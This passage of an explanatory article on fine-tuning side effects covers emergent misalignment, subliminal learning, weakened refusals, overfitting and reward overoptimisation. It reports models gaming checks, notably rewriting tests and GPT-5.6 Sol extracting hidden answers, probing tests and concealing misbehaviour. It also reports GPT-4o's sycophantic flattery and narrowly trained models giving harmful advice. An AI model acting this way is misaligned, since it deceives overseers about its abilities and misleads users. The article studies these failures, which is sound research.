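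A single evil persona is still too simple an explanation. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one kind of behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

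### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

Persona features do not explain why training produces a broad change when a narrow one would fit the examples just as well. Evans told Qureshi that neural networks can learn very specific behaviours, and that nobody can fully explain why the change is broad. His best guess is that pre-training text hardly ever contains an assistant who is malicious only when writing Python. A generally bad character would be more common, and so a more probable match for the examples.

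Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025 and 2026) attribute the broad changes in behaviour to the training process itself. They argue that a general solution is easier to learn and more stable than a narrow one.

A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose the badness of an answer is $3g + n$ on code and $3g$ on every other subject, so $g$ affects all answers and $n$ affects only those on code. Both weights start at 0, and the training examples require a badness of 1 on code. Gradient descent goes to $g = 0.3$ and $n = 0.1$, because badness on code rises three times as fast with $g$ as with $n$. This raises the badness on other subjects to 0.9. The weights move a distance of 0.32, compared with 1 for the narrow solution, $g = 0$ and $n = 1$.

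The general solution in this example is also more stable in one sense. If training continues with a small penalty on the size of the weights, a model that starts from the narrow solution drifts towards the general one and does not drift back.

This argument depends on the shared weight having a strong effect. If $g$ had only a third of the effect of $n$, instead of three times as much, the badness on other subjects would be 0.1. Nadaf provides some evidence from three real misaligned models, in which the total curvature along the main directions of fine-tuning was about seven times that along the same number of random directions. Small moves in those directions therefore have large effects, as the argument requires. However, any fine-tuning might well move a model in directions with more curvature than random ones.

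If the effect spreads because the training examples are ambiguous, unambiguous examples should change where it spreads. Evans described a test in which the training recipes for fish and seafood contained a harmful ingredient and the others were normal. The fine-tuned model behaved well in general but badly whenever a prompt involved the sea. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

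Clarke and colleagues found that adding ordinary examples can strengthen the broad effect of narrow training. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked it to name a bird and the answer was an outdated name from Audubon. When Michael asked about other things, 8.1 per cent of the answers showed a 19th-century persona. After they added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with names still in use today, the rate rose to 71.9 per cent for Michael but stayed low for other users.

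They explain this with a simple regression model, much like the example with two weights. Suppose the stronger weight responds to the request for a bird and the weaker one to the name Michael. With only outdated names in the training data, the weight for Michael ends up at 0.1, so his questions on other subjects hardly bring out the persona. When the data also includes modern names, bird requests without Michael must score 0, which pushes the weight for birds to 0 and the weight for Michael to 1.

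Diluting bad data with good data is therefore not a reliable fix. The model may pass ordinary tests because it has learned to misbehave only in certain contexts.

### Subliminal learning

In these experiments, a person who read all the training examples could guess what they had in common. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case in which that seems impossible. They gave a model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed any text other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the result. The student came to prefer owls too. This effect, which they call subliminal learning, requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights.

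Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealized version, in which both models take a single small gradient step. The proof is short for a squared loss. Let $L_T$ be the loss that gives the teacher its trait. The teacher moves from the shared starting weights by $\delta = -\eta\nabla L_T$, which changes its outputs on an input $x$ by about $J_x\delta$, where $J_x$ again holds the gradients of the outputs. The student takes a step with learning rate $\eta'$ to imitate these outputs, so its weights move by $\Delta\theta_S = \eta'\sum_x J_x^{\top}J_x\delta$. The effect on the trait's loss is

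$$\nabla L_T\cdot\Delta\theta_S = -\frac{\eta'}{\eta}\sum_x \lVert J_x\delta\rVert^2 \le 0$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so to first order the student never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever inputs it trains on. It moves towards the trait if the teacher's step changed any of the outputs the student imitates.

The two-weight model from the section on mathematical explanations illustrates this. Training the teacher to raise its output on $a$ by 1 also raises its output on $b$ by 0.6. A student that learns only to match the teacher on $b$ moves its weights by $(0.36, 0.48)$, which raises its output on $a$ by 0.36. If the student had started from other weights, its gradients for $a$ and $b$ might have had an overlap of −0.6 instead, and the same training on $b$ would then have lowered its output on $a$ by 0.36.

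This theorem applies only when the two models share their starting weights, both steps are small, and the student imitates the teacher's outputs directly. Like the spillover theorem, it covers a simplified kind of training, whereas real students take many steps on filtered text. It also gives only the direction of the effect, which could be too small to notice.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile in open models. It depends on the rank of the LoRA matrices, which limits how many independent directions the weight update can use. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent at rank 32 but 22.0 per cent at rank 256. Across the animals they tested,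 the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The prompt mattered as much. The training examples all began with the standard Qwen introduction, which gives the model's name and maker. Without that introduction, the figure fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues also found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

The title of their paper is probably an overstatement. The theorem does not involve LoRA, and Evans told Qureshi that similar effects occur in tiny neural networks. The strongest results in language models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the company does not disclose how that service works. The service may use LoRA, or some other method that happens to favour the effect.

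Some failures to find subliminal learning may also come from a lack of contrast in the data. Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model to answer only in German and collected 5,000 lists of numbers that it wrote for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the student answered 72.0 per cent of Michael's questions in German. When they instead used twenty times as many of the teacher's lists, the student answered at most 4.0 per cent in German.

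### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The effect still appears in *RefusalGuard* (2026), where training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did.

Recent papers suggest that the model still recognizes a dangerous request but no longer refuses it. In models that process speech, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless training suppressed refusals but left the models' ability to detect harm intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly attributes the loss of safety to a disrupted mechanism near the model's output, which would also explain why safety can recover. This resembles the thin wrapper that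 Jain and colleagues found in small models.

An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. This is a different side effect from weak refusals, where a model helps people who ask for something harmful. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The model became emergently misaligned, but they saw no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests.

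### Fragile effects or orderly generalization

The reported rates depend heavily on how answers are graded, which is one reason to suspect that these effects are fragile. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers several ways, changing the grading model and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

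Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data that was merely odd. Of its coherent answers, 5.88 per cent counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.52 per cent after training on toilet humour. Perhaps such data suggests a character who enjoys provoking people. It may also be that any unusual data weakens a model's safety training, in which case some apparent emergent misalignment has little to do with what the examples imply.

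Recovery may also depend on superficial details, such as answer length. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment of a GPT-4o model almost completely with 35 training steps on secure code, using four examples per step. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. Rao and colleagues initially saw an equally fast recovery in their Qwen model after about 40 examples of good financial advice, and the model seemed to resist further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

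The best evidence that fine-tuning generalizes in an orderly way is that the new behaviour matches the training examples. A model trained on outdated bird names behaves as if it were in the 19th century, and one trained on examples about poisoned seafood gives dangerous answers about the sea. If fine-tuning disturbed the model at random, there would be no reason to expect this match. Separate training runs also change the model in similar ways. Nadaf compared three models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports, and found a shared direction in their activations with an overlap of 0.90, compared with 0.11 by chance.

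Sensitivity to the data doesn't necessarily count against this view. If a model draws conclusions from its examples, a reason for the request or the name of the user should make a difference. The length of the answers and the rank of a LoRA matrix are harder to explain this way, because they give no information about the assistant's character. They affect how strong a side effect is, or whether it appears at all, so the side effect is hard to predict even when its form makes sense in hindsight.

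Very little of this variation seems to come from chance in the student's training. Nief and colleagues repeated their experiments with different random seeds and found that the results depended much more on which numbers the teacher happened to write.

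## Experiments on overfitting to data and to a reward

A model that learns to give bad advice about cars and then also gives bad advice about money has generalised from its examples in a way its developers didn't want, which is a different problem from overfitting. Developers usually check for overfitting by comparing the loss on training text with the loss on held-out text, but this comparison is often unreliable in large models.

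### Why a single pass leaves little gap

A gap between training and test loss appears when a model predicts text it has already trained on better than it predicts new text. This hardly happens in pre-training if the model sees each text only once, because the training program calculates the loss on each batch before it updates the weights, so the recorded training loss is also measured on unseen text. Measuring the loss on earlier batches again might not show much of a gap either, since a model can lose what it learned from a single passage, as in Speck and Shepard's experiment.

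*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that most early developers of large language models made a single pass through their data. But the supply of public human writing grows more slowly than the demand for training text, so developers increasingly train on the same text more than once, and overfitting can return.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion weights, for up to 1,500 passes. A few repeats did little harm. A model with 8.7 billion weights that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a held-out loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They summarised their results in a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

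$$D' = U + 15\,U\left(1 - e^{-r/15}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $r$ is the number of repeats after the first pass. By this formula, four passes over the same text help as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes help as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times as much, however many passes are made. In the formula, extra repeats help less and less but never do harm. In some of the paper's runs, however, such as those with 44 passes, the loss started to rise partway through training.

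### Repeated text and model size

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the harm directly. They trained models with 23 to 361 million weights on repeated text and compared them with models trained on the same total amount of fresh text. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

$$\Delta L = 0.020\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)\,N}{U}$$

where $R$ is the number of passes, $N$ the number of weights and $U$ the number of different tokens. If a model with 100 million weights makes four passes over a billion tokens, $z$ is 0.3 and repetition costs about 0.006 bits per byte. For a model three times as large, $z$ is 0.9 and the cost is 0.018. If the amount of text triples as well, $z$ goes back to 0.3.

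Differences in the amount of training text help to explain why studies disagree about whether larger models overfit more. With a fixed amount of text, Chai and Xiong got the lowest loss after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million weights, but after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the text in proportion to the model's size, the best number of passes hardly changed.

Chai and Xiong also compared each model with one that had made a single pass over the same text. Tokens in the second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, counting repeats, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per weight, this took about ten passes. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives about 25. The newer results are much less favourable to heavy repetition,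 though the two studies used different training recipes. In about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could check, the model ended up worse than after a single pass.

The order of the repeats also affects the loss. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text several times in a row before moving on, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the same repeats out.

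Developers can reduce this kind of overfitting with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a model with 300 million weights, trained on 200 million tokens of text, did best after 8 passes over the text with the default weight decay. With 16 times as much decay, it did best after 16 passes and reached a lower loss. Larger models needed more decay. According to the study, this is a sign that they overfit more. But *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that strong weight decay makes a model worse when there is plenty of fresh text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that smaller batches can also help.

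### More examples and worse answers

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers often make several passes over them. In one set of experiments, more data made the answers worse, even though adding data is the standard remedy for overfitting.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights to answer factual questions from memory. They first tested how often each original model completed each fact correctly, then sorted the facts into five groups, from unknown to well known. Each fine-tuning run made a single pass over examples from one group.

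Ye and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about 240 training examples. When they trained Llama-3-8B on facts it didn't know, its accuracy was 8.86 percentage points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240. They also report a drop of up to 14 per cent, but this appears to compare 1,920 unknown facts with 240 that the model partly knew, so it reflects both the number of examples and the model's familiarity with them.

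Familiarity with the training facts had a large effect of its own. With 1,920 examples, Llama-3-8B scored 45.5 per cent after training on unknown facts and 57.5 per cent after training on facts it had completed correctly 25 to 50 per cent of the time. Llama-3-70B scored 40.8 and 54.9 per cent, so the gap was no smaller in the larger model. Training on unknown facts also damaged existing knowledge. On the facts that Llama-3-8B had known best, it scored 83.5 per cent after training on unknown facts, compared with 93.2 per cent after training on well-known ones.

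Ye and colleagues then tried to undo the damage by restoring the original values of the weights that had changed most. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B after training on 1,920 examples.

| Share of weights reset | Trained on unknown facts | Trained on partly known facts | Trained on well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.96% | 58.80% | 55.22% |
| 5% | 49.85% | 61.10% | 57.34% |
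| 20% | 54.81% | 62.21% | 58.66% |
| 40% | 55.44% | 59.97% | 56.50% |
| 60% | 1.48% | 1.62% | 0.60% |

Resetting 20 per cent of the weights removed about 92 per cent of the total change and improved accuracy in all three cases. Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90 per cent of the change was unnecessary. Large resets are not safe, however. In the last row, resetting 60 per cent of the weights removed almost 99 per cent of the change, but the model could hardly answer anything. For the two groups of facts not in the table, resetting 40 per cent lowered accuracy to 22 and 7 per cent. A partial reset creates a combination of weights that no training run has tested, and this combination can fail even if it is very close to the weights of a working model.

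The decline looks more like forgetting and is probably not overfitting in the usual sense. Resetting weights also improved scores on the training examples, so the changes it removed had not been helping the model fit them. With a batch size of 8, going from 240 to 1,920 examples also increased training steps from 30 to 240, all at the same peak learning rate. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a lower rate might have prevented some of the damage.

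### Better text from an overfitted model

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) got nearly the opposite result in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*. They deliberately overfitted language models, and the models wrote better. Their method, which they call hyperfitting, was to fine-tune each model on 2,000 short extracts from stories, making 20 passes, until the training loss was close to zero.

People then compared the models' continuations of new texts with the human originals. The models always chose the most probable next token, which often produces repetitive text. The table shows the share of continuations that people judged at least as good as the original. Each text was 256 tokens long, including the opening.

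| Model | Before hyperfitting | After hyperfitting |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 34.4% | 52.4% |

The models had not simply memorised good sentences. Fewer than 2 per cent of their texts shared a sequence of more than 10 tokens with the training data, and blocking such sequences made little difference to the ratings. But the improvement was partly due to the original models' weak method of choosing words. When the original 8-billion-weight model instead chose at random among probable tokens, it scored 38.5 per cent, only about four points below the hyperfitted one. On texts half as long, the two scored almost the same.

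Test loss, however, got worse. The 8-billion-weight model's perplexity on the human texts rose from 13 to 103. Test loss heavily penalises a model that is confident in one word when the writer chose another, as one of Carlsson and colleagues' examples shows. After the word "Manchester" in a news text, the original model gave "United" a probability of 42 per cent and "City", the word actually used, 21 per cent. The hyperfitted model gave them 93 and 2 per cent. The loss at that position rose from 1.6 to 3.9, although both models gave "United" the higher probability and either word could have made a sensible sentence.

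Higher confidence alone does not explain the better writing. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) made the original TinyLlama as confident as a hyperfitted copy without changing how it ranked possible next tokens. About 60 per cent of its pairs of neighbouring tokens were still repeats, compared with 14 per cent for the hyperfitted copy. The hyperfitted copy's token differed from the original's in 43 per cent of cases. Training only the last five layers was enough to produce the improvement.

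Hyperfitting is also sensitive to small changes in training. When Carlsson and colleagues swapped the order of two of the 2,000 training extracts, about 30 per cent of the model's top predictions changed. Shuffling all the extracts changed about as many. They used the same random seed each time, but they would need to repeat a run with nothing changed to show how much of the difference came from rounding in the hardware. Hyperfitting improved the writing of every language model they tested, so the improvement seems to have a consistent cause, even if the particular words vary between runs.

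### Repetition and test loss in reasoning models

Repeating a small dataset can also help a model solve problems. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long worked solutions. They kept training at 51,200 steps and varied the number of different examples. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

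| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B's loss on held-out solutions rose with more passes, even as its accuracy improved. A developer who stopped training when that loss began to rise would have missed most of the accuracy gain.

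Much of the improvement came from models finishing their answers more often. Olmo3-7B models finished 24 per cent of their attempts after one pass through the training data, compared with about 89 per cent after 32 passes. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. The models therefore seem to have learned how to work through a problem, or to make better use of what they already knew, more than they learned new facts. This may be why repetition helped here while additional unknown facts did harm in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

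Too much repetition still hurt the Qwen models, especially the smaller one. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model can predict almost every token in its training examples. Qwen3-4B could predict 96 per cent of those tokens after 8 passes, when its test accuracy was highest, and 99.9 per cent after 16. The researchers found no extra forgetting on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but such tests can miss much of the damage from fine-tuning.

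Test loss is still a good measure of how well a model predicts text, which is the aim of pre-training. After fine-tuning, test loss can rise while the model's writing or problem-solving improves. Ye and colleagues' results show that even a single pass over the data, which leaves little opportunity for memorisation, can make factual answers worse. Developers therefore need to test the kinds of output they want the model to produce.

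### Too much optimisation against a reward

Testing outputs solves the problem only if the test measures quality well. In reinforcement learning, the score often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when training pushes a language model's score too high (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022).

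Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, who would have cost too much, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the true reward throughout.

They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true reward followed these curves:

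$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$ with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the true reward is 1.6 at $d = 2$ and peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. It then falls back to 1.6 at $d = 8$ and to zero at $d = 10$, where all the benefit is gone. The proxy reward keeps rising during this decline, so the developer can't tell from the training score when to stop.

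The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually after its peak. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it peaks at about 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and reaches zero when $d$ is 7.4. Reinforcement learning also required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar improvement, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation.

Best-of-$n$ changes no weights, so the decline cannot come only from side effects of weight updates. Selecting answers with a faulty score is enough to cause it.

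Random errors in the score explain part of the problem. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then be only 1 point better on average, because half of its advantage comes from noise. Higher-scoring answers would still be better on average, so this kind of noise cannot make the true reward fall. A fall requires another kind of error, such as the reward model consistently overrating a certain type of answer.

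The curves are smooth enough to use for prediction. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. A developer could estimate how much optimisation is too much without knowing which flaw in the reward model the answers will exploit.

### The effects of model size and preference data

Larger reward models gave better results. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of reward model, so the benefit came from a smaller $\beta$, which postpones the decline. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

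The size of the language model had less effect on overfitting to the objective. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights, using the same reward model for both. The larger model wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. But its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true rewards was nearly the same.

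A penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping early, and it did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work found similar curves for methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted those judgements well. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for a smooth rise and fall than for one exact formula. In the same study, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

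Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the average improvement in true reward is at most

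$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, a thousand comparisons allow an improvement of at most $3.9\sigma$, and a million allow $5.4\sigma$. So a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38 per cent. With a thousand comparisons, the limit also stops rising once $K$ reaches 7.6, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

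Aouad and colleagues tested this relation with a reward model of 70 billion weights as the true judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted pattern explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. However, they tested best-of-$n$ and a method that reweights the model's answers, not reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about other answers, whereas a useful reward model has to generalise. The limit levels off instead of falling, so it describes the best possible outcome, not what happens when a developer optimises too far.

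A model can start overfitting to a proxy reward early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. After training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

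Changing how the reward adjusts the probabilities might not prevent this. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes research in which rewarding correct answers concentrated probability on a few of them, while penalising wrong answers spread it over the alternatives. Penalties may therefore keep answers more varied, but they cannot correct a score that marks bad answers as good.

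### Cheating on programming tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. For example, a model asked to write a program might change the tests so that they always pass. This could have wider side effects if the model learns a general habit of cheating instead of one trick.

Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial examples of such cheating, in which the answers skipped the tests, altered them, or contained the results needed to pass them. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers on their main evaluation, unlike the models trained on bad advice.

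The researchers then looked for subtler problems, including deception about tool use, sabotage of oversight and invented facts. They concluded that training on reward hacking does cause some misaligned behaviour. The toxic persona feature was also more active in this model than in one trained on honest solutions, even on questions where neither model gave a misaligned answer. A test for openly harmful answers alone could therefore miss this side effect. But the model learned from examples that someone else had written, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model discovers reward hacks itself during reinforcement learning.

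Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

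The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting these attempts as failures may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

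METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. This does not show that learning to cheat led to concealment, because both could come from other parts of its training. METR also does not identify the cause of the cheating. A training reward for passing tests could teach a model to exploit them, but METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. Finding the cause would require comparing versions of the model trained with different rewards on the same tasks and prompts.

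## Reports from deployed systems

Anyone can compare a deployed model's answers before and after an update, but usually only the developer knows what changed in training. OpenAI has investigated two side effects in ChatGPT and published its findings. In an earlier dispute about GPT-4, outsiders had to infer what had happened from the answers alone.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They put the same questions to the March and June versions, which OpenAI offered to programmers as dated copies. In their original test, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse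 over Time*.

All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version nearly always answered that these were prime too, and the June version nearly always answered that they were composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

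Their reply distinguishes capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does when given a particular prompt. They argue that capabilities come from pre-training, which developers don't repeat for an update, so an update should mostly change behaviour. That is too strong as a general rule, since fine-tuning can cause losses that a better prompt only partly reverses. In this case, though, the evidence supports them, and much of it comes from the revised version of the paper they were criticising.

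For the revision, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. They also added a task in which GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) On both tasks, they compared a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning with one that did not.

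| Task | Prompt | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Prime or composite | Step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers | Answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Counting happy numbers | Step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The June version had stopped writing out the steps, even when the prompt asked for them. Its average answer about happy numbers was 10 characters long, compared with 2,164 for the March version. When neither version wrote any steps, the June version was slightly better at this task. The fall in accuracy from 83.6 to 35.2 per cent therefore seems to result from leaving out the steps, and isn't evidence that the model had become worse at arithmetic.

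The prime-number test is a weak measure of ability even with composites included. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84 per cent, which is what the March version scored. The March version may have done more than follow such a rule on some questions. Chen and colleagues read eight of its worked answers and found the logic mostly sound, but one answer listed every prime that could divide 19,997 and stated that none did, without doing any of the divisions. The June version called nearly every number composite, which is correct for half the numbers in this test.

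GPT-3.5's score on the prime-number test rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent over the same period, apparently for an equally superficial reason. The March version tended to write "No" before working through the problem, and sometimes then reached the opposite conclusion. The June version worked through the problem before answering.

The paper's programming result has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues measured how often the model's unedited output would run and pass a set of tests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the newer GPT-4 lost marks for adding explanatory text around its code, so an answer could fail even if the code was correct.

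The distinction mattered little to people who had built software on GPT-4, because a prompt that used to work could stop working either way. The cause also remained unknown. Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that one version might have been fine-tuned on more questions about primes and the other on more questions about composites. Outsiders could not check either explanation, and the software developer Simon Willison (2023) remarked that the lack of release notes might be the biggest story.

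### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its responses were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

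OpenAI's short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals at once. The April update combined changes meant, among other things, to make better use of feedback, of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and of newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

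Testing reward changes one at a time can miss a failure that they cause together. In a hypothetical example, a frank answer scores 6 points more than a flattering one under the old rewards, and each of three changes adds 2.5 points to the flattering answer's score. The frank answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes. After all three, the flattering answer scores 1.5 points higher, and reinforcement learning begins to make flattery more likely instead of less likely.

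OpenAI also tested the combined model. It did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of everyone else. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so this one had the same weakness as the new reward and could miss the model's overfitting to that objective. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a sycophantic model will do well on both.

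Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable metrics instead, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to include tests for sycophancy in its release process and to let problems of this kind block a launch.

The timing leaves little doubt that the update was responsible, but it is much less clear which part of it was. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Properly separating the three suspected changes would require training a model with each of their eight possible combinations and measuring sycophancy in each. OpenAI's account describes no such experiment. The account was still unusually informative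 for its time, and Willison (2025), who had found the first statement thin, compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage.

### The goblins

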